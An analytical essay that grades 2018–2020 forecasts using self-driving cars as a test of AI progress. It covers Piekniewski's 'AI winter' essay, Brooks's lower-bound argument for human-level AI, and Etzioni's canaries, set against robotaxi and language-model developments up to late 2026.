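Much of the theory behind this scepticism came from Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had briefly run Uber's AI lab. In *Deep Learning* (January 2018), he asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reported that he identified ten hurdles, including the need for huge amounts of data, and warned that overselling could bring another AI winter. In his essay, Piekniewski praised Marcus but did not agree with all of Marcus's ideas about AI.

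In July, Russell Brandom brought Marcus's case to a wider audience in an article for The Verge, a technology news site, which is reproduced in Triple Ace Tech's *Self-driving cars are headed toward AI* (2018). Marcus distinguished between interpolation, in which a system sorts a new picture among similar ones it has seen, and generalisation, in which it handles something unlike what it has seen. A network that has seen thousands of housecats and jaguars still cannot recognise an ocelot without pictures of ocelots. More data will solve driving if it is mostly interpolation, but if it requires generalisation, the cars will meet each strange accident as if for the first time.

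Marcus did not claim to know which it was, and called driverless cars "a scientific experiment where we don't know the answer". This was a more careful position than Piekniewski's. Marcus asked whether driving would expose a general weakness of deep learning, while Piekniewski concluded from driving that deep learning was in decline. Marcus's example of a field that had already hit this problem was chatbots, which he said were "not any good", though they have been deep learning's best-known product since late 2022.

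Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor, told Brandom that errors in perception and decisions were hard to separate, because Uber's car had been unsure what it saw and so had done nothing. Ng, who sat on the board of a self-driving company, replied that safety also depends on people behaving predictably. He thought many companies' cars could handle someone on a pogo stick at a crosswalk, but not in the middle of a motorway, and he wanted governments to ask people to be "lawful and considerate". In August Marcus told Bloomberg that "the AI we would really need hasn't yet arrived". The Outline quoted this remark while mocking Ng's suggestion.

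Brandom mentioned that sceptics saw a plateau in the disengagement reports, though he did not name Piekniewski. Other writers soon connected the two pieces, and Mind Matters' *Self-driving cars hit an unnoticed pothole* (2018) discussed them together. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Apple wraps itself in AI just in time for another ‘AI winter’* (2018) used The Verge's article to warn Apple's investors about machine learning in general, making explicit the inference from driving to AI that Piekniewski had left unstated.

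In August, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* gave self-driving cars as the main reason to fear a winter, and cited Piekniewski on the slowing of deep learning. It also quoted Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that companies would have to cut safety drivers' interventions by more than 60% every year to launch in the early 2020s, and that he did not believe they were anywhere near that. According to the California reports for that year, Waymo cut its disengagements per mile by about 49% and Cruise by about 76%. Moore was therefore too pessimistic about the leaders in 2018, although one good year does not show that they could keep it up.

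### Replies and an update

Some critics objected to judging AI as a whole by self-driving cars. In a Tildes forum thread named after the essay, *AI winter is well on its way*, someone who worked in the field wrote that it was "equally extreme" to announce a winter because AI made silly mistakes on extremely hard problems such as driving. The commenter had lived through the end of the last winter and recalled that research and applications had continued without the media hype. Ann Miura-Ko, a venture capitalist on Lyft's board, told Brandom that people were wrong to count anything short of full autonomy as a failure.

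Others pointed to demand. *Will an "A.I. Winter" Actually Impact Artificial Intelligence Jobs?* (2018), from the technology jobs site Dice, cited a McKinsey estimate that only about 10,000 people had the skills to meet rising demand for AI. In Hacker Noon's *Why we are not heading into an AI winter*, the founder of Talla, an AI company, argued that research news was slowing because engineers were busy turning research into products. He wrote that none of Talla's potential customers had a budget for AI two years earlier, and that the more progressive ones now did. He was selling AI to those customers, but changes in their budgets are more relevant to a funding winter than tweets are.

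In late October, Piekniewski (2018) updated the essay in *AI winter*, reporting that it had nearly a quarter of a million views and adding evidence mostly about driving. Tesla had stopped treating the coast-to-coast drive as a priority and had removed the Full Self-Driving option from its order pages. He quoted press reports that Waymo's cars had trouble with left turns and merging onto motorways, and that a source at GM had said of Cruise that "nothing is on schedule". He also quoted a tweet in which François Chollet, who wrote a popular deep learning library, said that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014 but that progress was the slowest in five years.

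His evidence from outside driving held up less well. He cited the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Google DeepMind's programs had not solved, as a sign of slow progress. Within days he added a note that OpenAI had solved it.

Piekniewski also answered readers who thought he had predicted that hype was fading. He now stressed that hype is a lagging indicator and should stay high until investors run out of money. This makes his forecast hard to test, because continued enthusiasm would be consistent with a coming winter.

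### Grading the predictions

Piekniewski was right that self-driving cars would be late, and he said so when executives were still giving dates for their arrival. Cruise missed its 2019 launch, and by June 2021 many computer scientists expected fully driverless cars to take at least another decade, according to The Next Web's *Why the dream of truly driverless cars is slowly dying* (2021). In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, a leading developer, according to The Week's *Are self-driving cars still an impossible dream?*

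Piekniewski's stronger claim, that driving was the use of AI least likely to work, has held up less well. By July 2025 Waymo had about 400 robotaxis in Los Angeles, according to a commenter in an online discussion of the essay that Frontpage copied. That commenter still thought the prediction had held up, because the city has more than six million cars and the companies were losing money. Another replied that the growth rate matters more than the total, since ten doublings multiply a fleet a thousandfold. strangecosmos argues in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* that even Waymo's cars are not fully autonomous. Piekniewski could accept this argument, since he had already said that remotely monitored cars would not prove autonomy. By the ordinary standard of a paid ride with nobody in the driver's seat, he was too pessimistic.

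He was right that scaling up computing power required much more data, but the data did not have to come from games. Language model developers used text from the web, and their models kept improving as they grew. Few people saw this clearly in 2018, and some well-placed people still doubted it later. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* (2019) quotes Facebook's head of AI, who said in late 2019 that the industry would hit a wall with ever-larger systems, and "in many ways we already have".

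Piekniewski was wrong about funding for AI as a whole. Venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70% more than in 2017, according to DeepLearning.AI's *AI Winter Sets In*. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, so it was hardly neutral about his critics, but the figures came from PricewaterhouseCoopers and CB Insights. PitchBook, a data company that evidently counted a wider set of companies, put the year's total at nearly $40 billion, according to a Wired report that Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's mailing service, reproduced. Herzberg died in March 2018, so her death did not halve investors' interest in AI. Piekniewski gave no date for the winter, but more than eight years later investment in AI is far above its 2018 level.

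Much of the disagreement came from the word "winter". At a discussion published as AIhub's *Can we avoid another AI winter* (2020), the roboticist Oskar von Stryk distinguished three meanings: cooler expectations, less funding and a lack of progress. Expectations of self-driving cars did cool within two years of the essay, so Piekniewski was right in the mildest sense, at least about cars. The car companies later went through a harsher winter, but investors had not treated self-driving cars and AI as a single bet. Vanian (2021), in *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*, observed that AI as a whole had escaped a winter. About a year later, Oreskovic (2022), in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, described a once red-hot sector that had lost its way.

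## Driving as a test for human-level AI: Brooks in 2019 and Etzioni in 2020

Piekniewski used driving to argue that deep learning was in decline. Two senior researchers soon used it to judge how far away human-level AI was. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do the full range of things people can do. Rodney Brooks argued in 2019 that AGI could not arrive before machines could drive. Oren Etzioni proposed in 2020 that human-level driving would be one sign that AGI was close.

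### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks had worked in AI since 1976, led a robotics group at MIT and founded several robot companies. In May 2019 he published a blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, that built on Chris Urmson's estimate that driverless cars would join traffic gradually over 30 to 50 years. Brooks trusted the estimate because Urmson was developing such cars and was not a pessimist by nature.

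Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Human-level AI would be able to drive a car, because people can.
2. Human-level AI therefore cannot arrive before machines can drive.
3. Machines will not be able to drive for another 30 to 50 years.
4. Human-level AI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away.

Human-level AI cannot arrive before machines can drive as people do. Counting from 2019, Urmson's figure of 30 to 50 years puts that kind of driving between 2049 and 2069, so by that estimate human-level AI cannot arrive before 2049.

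This would refute people who expected human-level AI soon. At a 2018 conference on the subject, 37% of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil still gave 2029. But Brooks also called the experts Martin Ford had surveyed for a recent book "wildly optimistic" on average, and their average answer was 2099. A lower bound of 2049, or even 2069, cannot show that 2099 is too early. Brooks relied on his belief that driving is "a very low bound", meaning that human-level AI will come long after it, but his post does not argue for this. He was one of Ford's 18 respondents and had answered 2200.

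The claim that driving must come before AGI is true by definition. One reader asked whether an AGI would be able to drive at all, since driving seemed closer to reflex than to reasoning. Brooks answered that a system is less general than a person, and so not AGI, if it can't do what people can be taught to do.

The same reasoning applies to every other task that people can learn, so human-level AI can't arrive before machines can cook dinner or translate poetry, either. But this doesn't tell us which of these tasks machines will learn first, so the lack of a self-driving car puts no limit on how soon they will diagnose diseases or write software. It also doesn't show that AI will be harmless until cars drive themselves, because a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything. Brooks moved too quickly from the claim that AGI was distant to the conclusion that nobody could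 yet say anything sensible about its threats.

People can also run the argument backwards. Someone with separate reasons to expect human-level AI by 2035 can agree that driving must come first, and conclude that machines will drive by 2035 and Urmson is wrong. Urmson was presumably forecasting the work of car companies, not the chance that a general system would learn to drive along with everything else. So Brooks's argument should persuade only people who trust Urmson's forecast more than their own forecast for AGI. That was reasonable in 2019, because Urmson had worked on self-driving cars for over ten years, while Brooks complained that he could find no plan for building AGI among its enthusiasts.

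### A date for spread, used as a date for capability

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that machines will not be able to drive for another 30 to 50 years. A reader, Trent Eady, posted other interviews under the essay in which Urmson was more specific. Urmson told The Verge that he expected small deployments within five years, after which the cars would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". In another interview he spoke of tens of thousands of vehicles on the road within five years.

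Urmson's longer figure was therefore about how long driverless cars would take to spread. That depends on how fast factories build the cars, how long people keep their old ones and what regulators allow, so the capability could arrive well before the cars are widespread. Even if human-level AI arrived in 2030, the last human-driven cars might not leave the road until 2060.

Brooks replied that Eady was "mining words". He said that Urmson clearly meant level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, and that the early deployments would run in limited areas, where a car can stop when it cannot handle a situation. Brooks was right to focus on level 5, because human-level AI could drive anywhere a person can, and a taxi confined to one district would not disprove the argument. But none of the remarks that he and Eady quoted mentions level 5. Brooks had a forecast of when cars that can drive anywhere would be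 common, but his argument depended on when the first one would exist.

Brooks thought level 5 would take even longer, and that people would get self-driving cars within Urmson's time frame only where they modified the roads. Several readers suggested modifying the roads to speed things up. Brooks called this irrelevant because he was comparing human-level AI with driving on ordinary roads. His logic was right, but it means that self-driving cars could become common on modified roads without any machine having passed his test.

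Eady also quoted two engineers who thought driving was easier than it looked. Alex Kendall, chief technology officer of the self-driving start-up Wayve, pointed out that a car has few actions to choose from and needs no long-term memory or strategy. Jeff Schneider, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had worked for Uber's self-driving unit, said that a car only has to look a few seconds ahead. It also gets constant feedback on how well it is doing, unlike a program that has to find its way through a maze before it scores a point.

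Brooks answered that predicting which research would succeed was "a fools errand". It had taken 30 years to get from backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing errors back through their layers, to deep learning. This is a good reason to doubt both Kendall's optimism and a lower bound that rests on one engineer's forecast. Brooks told another reader that he had started giving 2300 as his date for AGI to illustrate the "absolute inanity" of predicting when people will understand intelligence.

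In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026, Brooks argued that people make badly wrong predictions when they jump between four time scales. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build within months. Software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. A technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy. Self-driving cars were one of his examples of slow deployment, since he had first heard a talk about one in 1987. By this scheme, Brooks made the same mistake in 2019, when he used Urmson's 30 to 50 years, a deployment time, to date a research result. The 2026 post doesn't mention the earlier argument.

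### How Brooks scored himself

Brooks tests his forecasts more openly than most people in the field. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, and he has graded it every year since. In his 2019 essay he correctly predicted that on 31 December 2020 there would be no Tesla taxis carrying paying passengers to destinations of their choice on ordinary streets without a safety driver. He was less careful when he wrote that no test on public roads anywhere had managed without a safety driver, because Waymo's minivans had been running with nobody in the driver's seat since 2017.

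Brooks's forecasts of how fast driverless cars would spread have held up well. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In a July post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he declared this prediction safe 18 months early. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to expand from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

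Brooks's record on capability is harder to judge. He had also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he noted that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category covers achievements that resemble what he predicted but fall short of what companies had promised.

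His main reason is that people still help the cars. He writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they meet something they cannot handle, and that outsiders believe this happens every few miles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation that they could go. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked junctions.

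This objection matters if driving is a test for human-level AI, because cars need remote help at the moments that require the most judgement. It is less convincing as a defence of the 2018 forecast. In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction to count services with remote helpers, which was generous because it made the prediction easier to prove wrong. If he applied the same definition to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining objection would be that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. That objection has some force, because the prediction was about rides between any two places.

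Brooks later also used driving more loosely, as evidence about how people forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him comparing the hubris about self-driving cars in 2018 with the hubris about ChatGPT and AGI in 2023. This argument does not depend on any claim about which abilities come first, but it is weaker, because one episode of overconfidence does not show that the next one is equally mistaken.

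### Etzioni's four canaries

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and like Brooks he thought fears of superintelligent AI were overblown. He was tired of the argument over whether it was far away or could arrive in five years, and he wanted to put the question on "a more empirical footing", as he explained in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, an interview from October 2020. In an MIT Technology Review article in February 2020, he asked what would alert people that much more capable AI was coming. He called such warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because gas would overcome a bird before it harmed a person.

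He rejected two popular candidates. Victories in games such as Go did not count, because people had framed the problem and designed the solution, and the machine merely ran the algorithm. The Turing test, in which a person cannot tell a computer from a human in conversation, came too late to be a warning. A machine that truly passed it would already be at the human level. He proposed four others:

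| Canary | What would count | Where machines fell short in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | A program that decides what to learn, sets its own targets and labels its own data | People did all of this, and the machine did only the final statistical step |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving | The software could fail catastrophically in unusual situations |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting other doctors | Machines were better than people at analysing medical images, a small part of the job |
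| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Amazon's Alexa had no answer when he said that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do |

Etzioni included driving because it demands "life-critical, real-time decisions" in an unpredictable physical world shared with other drivers and pedestrians. His example of an unusual situation was a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He wrote that companies should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduce accidents, but that the canary would have fallen only when machines drove at a human level. By that standard he, like Brooks, would not have counted a taxi that works in only one district.

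In October 2020, Etzioni told Stanford's John Etchemendy that none of his four canaries, the warning signs that human-level AI was near, had fallen, and that fully autonomous cars were further away than people had thought. He found the formulation of learning problems the most interesting canary, and Etchemendy agreed that it was the best. Progress on the four has since been uneven. Machines now hold long conversations on rich topics, but no company claims a level 5 car.

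### A warning that something is near, a reason to think it far

Brooks and Etzioni both linked driving to human-level AI, but they drew different inferences. Brooks argued that human-level AI had to be far off because machines could not yet drive. Etzioni used driving as a canary, arguing that once machines succeed at it, people should conclude that human-level AI is getting close.

Brooks's ordering and Etzioni's canary require different things of G, the number of years from human-level driving to human-level AI (T_H = T_D + G). Brooks's requires only that G is not negative, so it would hold even if G were two centuries. A canary would be useless with a gap that long, because people could learn nothing from its collapse about the next few decades. Etzioni promised that there would be "ample time" after a canary collapsed to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross, so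 G also has to be longer than those preparations take.

Etzioni's writing about driving does not show that the gap between self-driving cars and human-level AI is the right size for driving to serve as a canary. Brooks thought driving was a very low bound, which implies a long gap and makes driving a poor canary. One of his readers thought a fully autonomous car would need almost complete AGI, which implies hardly any gap and no time to prepare. Brooks admitted he was unsure whether level 5 requires full AGI.

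Etzioni also found the canaries' survival reassuring. He endorsed Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and added that Ng would be right until the canaries started dying. But the absence of human-level driving shows only that human-level AI has not arrived. It follows that human-level AI is far away only if human-level driving is itself far away, as Brooks assumed, or if human-level AI would come long after it, as Etzioni assumed.

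### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reprinted the whole article with his comments between the paragraphs in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*. He agreed with much of it, including that progress in games was not conclusive and that human-level AI would probably be close once a machine could do a doctor's job or choose its own learning problems. He did not comment on the paragraph about driving.

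His main objection was to Etzioni's claim that the canaries would leave ample time to prepare. If the canaries fall only when human-level AI is close, people who wait for them will start preparing late, and preparation "might take several—even many!—years". Writing when COVID-19 looked as if it might become a pandemic, he compared Etzioni's position to refusing to fund the American public health agency until a local outbreak was already spreading. He also thought off-switches and red lines were a naive idea of what preparation would involve.

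Etzioni had compared planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Kokotajlo replied that people already prepare for less likely events, since drivers wear seat belts even though the chance of a car accident on any given day is small. This reply works only if human-level AI is more likely to arrive soon than a driver is to have an accident on a given day. Kokotajlo was confident that it was, but he gave no estimate.

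His argument about preparation is stronger because it does not depend on human-level AI arriving soon, only on a real chance that the preparations will take longer than G. A commenter added that some questions are worth answering well before any canary falls, such as which lines of research lead to AI that people can use safely. Another pointed out that progress on a canary can be fast. GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, had raised the best score from 63% to 71% on the kind of sentence puzzle that had defeated Alexa, while people scored about 92%.

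Etzioni also argued that worrying about distant AI takes attention away from present problems such as unemployment and unfair credit scoring. A fixed list of warning signs does not settle that argument, because it is about how to divide effort. Kokotajlo also complained that Etzioni had chosen the signs by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, proposed finding them more systematically by asking experts and mapping which advances depend on which.

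Driving also works as a canary only if the public can see when machines master it. Etchemendy worried that even if self-driving cars became far safer than human drivers, a jury would punish the company for any accident that an attentive person would have avoided. If lawsuits kept such cars off the roads, machines could reach human-level driving without the public noticing. Remote helpers cause the opposite problem by making the cars look more capable to passengers than they are.

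### How good a test driving is

The case for driving as a test begins with the variety of things a self-driving car can meet. Anything that fits on a road may appear in front of it, including people who react to the car, whereas a Go program always plays with the same board, pieces and rules. The car also has to decide within seconds, and its mistakes can kill people.

One of Brooks's readers described a 16-year-old on his first solo drive who sees a football roll into the street from a lawn where children are playing. He brakes because a child may run after it. In winter, on the same street, he sees a snowball of the same size roll off a lawn where children are building snowmen, and he drives over it. The two objects look and move alike, but the driver tells them apart because he understands what children want.

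Brooks later had a similar experience outside his house. A delivery truck was parked on his steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out from the back, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed off, but it tried twice more. He wrote that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

But a car can sometimes drive safely without such understanding, by braking for the snowball as well as the football and losing a few seconds. Eady argued more generally that most crashes come from a few common mistakes, so a car that avoids these could be safer than people even if rare events always confused it. Crash statistics alone therefore can't show that machines drive at a human level, which is presumably why Etzioni kept accident rates separate from his canary. He did not say what measurement would show human-level driving.

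Experts also disagreed about whether driving is a test of understanding or only of the amount of data. Eady quoted Wojciech Zaremba, who thought the data from Tesla's half a million cars "should be enough to cover every possible case". François Chollet held that no realistic amount of data covers everything a car can encounter. If Zaremba is right, a company could pass the test by collecting enough examples, and its success would be weak evidence that machines can handle what they have never seen. On Chollet's view, human-level driving would require that ability, so achieving it would be important for the rest of AI. Marcus had asked the same question in 2018 about interpolation and generalisation.

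The danger to life makes driving a demanding test, but mostly of reliability, which matters much less in uses such as photo search.

Driving also doesn't require much of what people can do. Kendall and Schneider pointed out that it takes few kinds of action and little planning beyond the next few seconds. A machine could drive perfectly without being able to hold a conversation or work out what to learn next, and Etzioni had separate canaries for those abilities.

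## How driving and other AI fields moved after 2018

If driving had been representative of AI, its progress should have sped up and slowed down at roughly the same times as progress in other AI fields. Enough has happened since Waymo opened its paid service in December 2018 to check this.

| Years | Driving | Language, code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Waymo opens a paid service near Phoenix with safety drivers. Cruise misses its launch date. | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 narrows the gap to people on sentence puzzles. |
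| 2020–2021 | Waymo opens rides without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix. Uber and Lyft sell their self-driving units. | OpenAI releases GPT-3, a much larger model. GitHub's Copilot starts suggesting code to programmers. |
| 2022 | Ford and Volkswagen close Argo AI. | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits. | OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scores in the top 10% on the American bar exam. |
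| 2024 | Waymo reaches 50,000 paid rides a week. GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis. | A survey finds that 40% of American adults use generative AI. |
| 2025 | Tesla starts supervised taxi rides in Austin. Waymo takes passengers onto California freeways. | Programmers take up coding agents, which write and run code with little help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind report gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad. |
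| 2026 | Waymo reports over 500,000 paid rides a week. California bars its cars from freeways. | AI solves an open problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, more or less on its own. |

Some entries in the right-hand column are weaker evidence than others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the bar exam mostly tests memorised knowledge, which suits language models, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. They add that most of the 40% of adults who used generative AI did so so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The Olympiad's own graders confirmed Google DeepMind's score but not OpenAI's. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, gave the verdict on the Erdős problem.

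Even so, progress in driving and in other AI fields clearly diverged. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen announced that they were closing the self-driving company Argo AI, and five weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The cars up to late 2026

Cruise's decline was the steepest. By 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona, and investors had valued it at $30 billion. That October, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. In December 2024, GM gave up on robotaxis and moved what was left of Cruise into driver assistance.

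Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service reached 14 cities in September, and it reached 15 by November. State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, but Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

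Waymo has also driven far enough to support some claims about safety. It says its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of July 2026. That is close to RAND's benchmark of 275 million miles without a death, but human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so injuries are still the better measure. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports the company's claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars.

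Waymo has done much worse on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company began freeway rides in California in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. Waymo recalled its fleet in June to fix the software and restarted the rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market but continued testing with people behind the wheel.

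Waymo also had problems on ordinary streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025, after some passed school buses displaying their stop signs, and a pause in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets.

Tesla started much later. It began supervised rides in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and had more than 1,300 by December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The 10 million figure comes from Tesla, which did not say whether it included supervised miles, though it probably did. In July, Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reported a much smaller unsupervised total, and TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* gives Tesla's own count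 of 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October. Tesla reports no injuries over those 3.1 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have caused about nine crashes with injuries over the same distance. If both numbers are right, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both come from Tesla. Federal regulators are also looking into reports that its cars were speeding near schools.

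### Whether driving is solved

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done". He said Waymo had few cars because they did not yet make economic sense. He also suspected that remote staff were more involved than passengers realised, and that companies had moved the driver out of sight rather than removed them. He said he did not know the details of Waymo's system, though he often rides in its cars.

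His point about numbers has weakened since. Waymo had about 2,000 taxis in August 2025 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026. But even 3,900 is less than 5% of the 82,000 cars that its 2018 deals with Jaguar and Fiat Chrysler allowed it to buy. A company that had solved driving would have a strong reason to put more cars on the road.

Waymo's executives avoid calling the problem solved. In June 2025, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov was asked when the cars would reach level 5. He put Waymo at level 4 and declined to give a date, saying that a car either needs a human behind the wheel or does not, and that "everything else is nuance". But Waymo's remote staff can choose a lane for a car when its software is uncertain, or draw a path for it.

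Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes three rides in Waymos, one in a Tesla and one in a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and calls them all basically flawless. The article does not treat this as evidence that the three systems were equally good, because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. Zoox's car also drove only to a dozen or so destinations picked by the company, and Tesla's had a safety driver. The article concludes that only large driverless services produce useful evidence.

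Some defenders of self-driving cars think people ask too much of them. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* makes this complaint about the reaction to Waymo's cars stalling at dark traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The complaint is fair when the problem is an embarrassing traffic jam, especially if the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it is less convincing for construction zones, where people work on foot and the cars made the same kind of mistake again after Waymo had tried to fix it.

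Waymo has solved driving in 15 metropolitan areas if "solved" means offering paid rides with an empty driver's seat on mapped city streets. It still can't drive everywhere a person can, which is what Brooks and Etzioni meant by solving driving. The construction zones also support *The Economist*'s worry about unusual situations, although roadworks are common.

### What researchers had expected

In mid-2016, before most of this happened, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would manage particular tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 people who had published at two leading conferences, 21% of those invited. For 32 milestones and several jobs, the team calculated the year by which the researchers collectively gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task. The table compares eight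 of these forecasts with what happened.

| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2022 | Late: robots were still much slower in 2022 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | Early: coding assistants did this by 2021 |
| Translate as well as an untrained fluent speaker | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely used languages |
| Assemble any Lego set with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | Late |
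| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Early: ChatGPT could often do this by 2023 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due; driverless freight runs only on limited routes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | About 25 years early, by a developer's own report |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely, including choosing them | 2059 | Disputed, but far ahead of the forecast |

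AI matched the best Putnam entrants before trucks could drive themselves, although the researchers had expected self-driving trucks to come first by 23 years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, more than any human entrant scored that year. DeepSeek arranged the grading itself, the problems had been public for a year, and the model used far more computing power than a normal chatbot reply, but even a much lower score would have come decades earlier than forecast.

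The researchers were more accurate about driving. Their date for truck driving was much later than executives' dates for robotaxis, and it may turn out to be only a few years early. Driving was slow compared with the executives' promises, but not compared with what machine learning researchers had expected. Language and mathematics moved surprisingly fast. Anyone who expected less of AI in other fields because of the delays in driving would have moved the Putnam date later, when it should have been decades earlier.

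All three physical tasks in the table are late or unfinished, while machines achieved most of the others on time or early. This pattern is suggestive, but the eight tasks are only a selection and the forecasts were rough. Each milestone question had at least 24 respondents, and some had hardly more. The answers depended heavily on wording. The surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when Grace's team asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% estimate was 122 years.

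### Etzioni's canaries in late 2026

Of Etzioni's four canaries, one has clearly fallen.

One of Etzioni's warning signs was a limited Turing test. Today's chatbots converse at length, and they can easily say whether a jumbo jet would fit through a window, a question he wrote was beyond machines in 2020. Some people still doubt that the models understand what they write. In 2025 Karpathy compared them to gifted children who can pass PhD-level quizzes but "don't really know what they're doing". But Etzioni's test was about conversation, and chatbots passed it within about three years of his article.

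Self-driving cars have not yet met the standard Etzioni set for his driving canary, though someone who accepts a level 4 taxi service as enough could say they have.

Progress toward AI doctors is harder to judge. Etzioni wrote that an AI doctor would have to "approximate the abilities of human doctors" across many tasks and unexpected circumstances. Google's experimental system AMIE outscored primary care doctors in a study published in 2025, in which actors played patients and typed their symptoms. The study covered the interviewing part of his description, but not examining a patient in person, following a case over months or taking responsibility for it, so AMIE has at most partly met that description.

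The remaining canary, a program that formulates its own learning problems, is the most disputed. Karpathy said in October 2025 that a language model could in principle write harder and harder problems for another model to learn from, but that he had seen no convincing case of it. Language models have improved a great deal in the more than a year since, so this canary may no longer be healthy, although people still choose the goals that the models pursue.

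Etzioni called the canaries "illustrative rather than comprehensive" and did not rank them, so the order in which AI reaches these milestones does not contradict him. But driving was not the first one reached, so it was a poor choice for anyone who wanted an early warning.

### Two readings of the record

Driving was arguably a misleading measure of AI progress. Car companies were closing or selling their self-driving units while language models were improving fastest, and driving picked up again only after chatbots were in wide use. Driving may now be following other AI fields. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that he hoped large models would help the cars handle rare situations.

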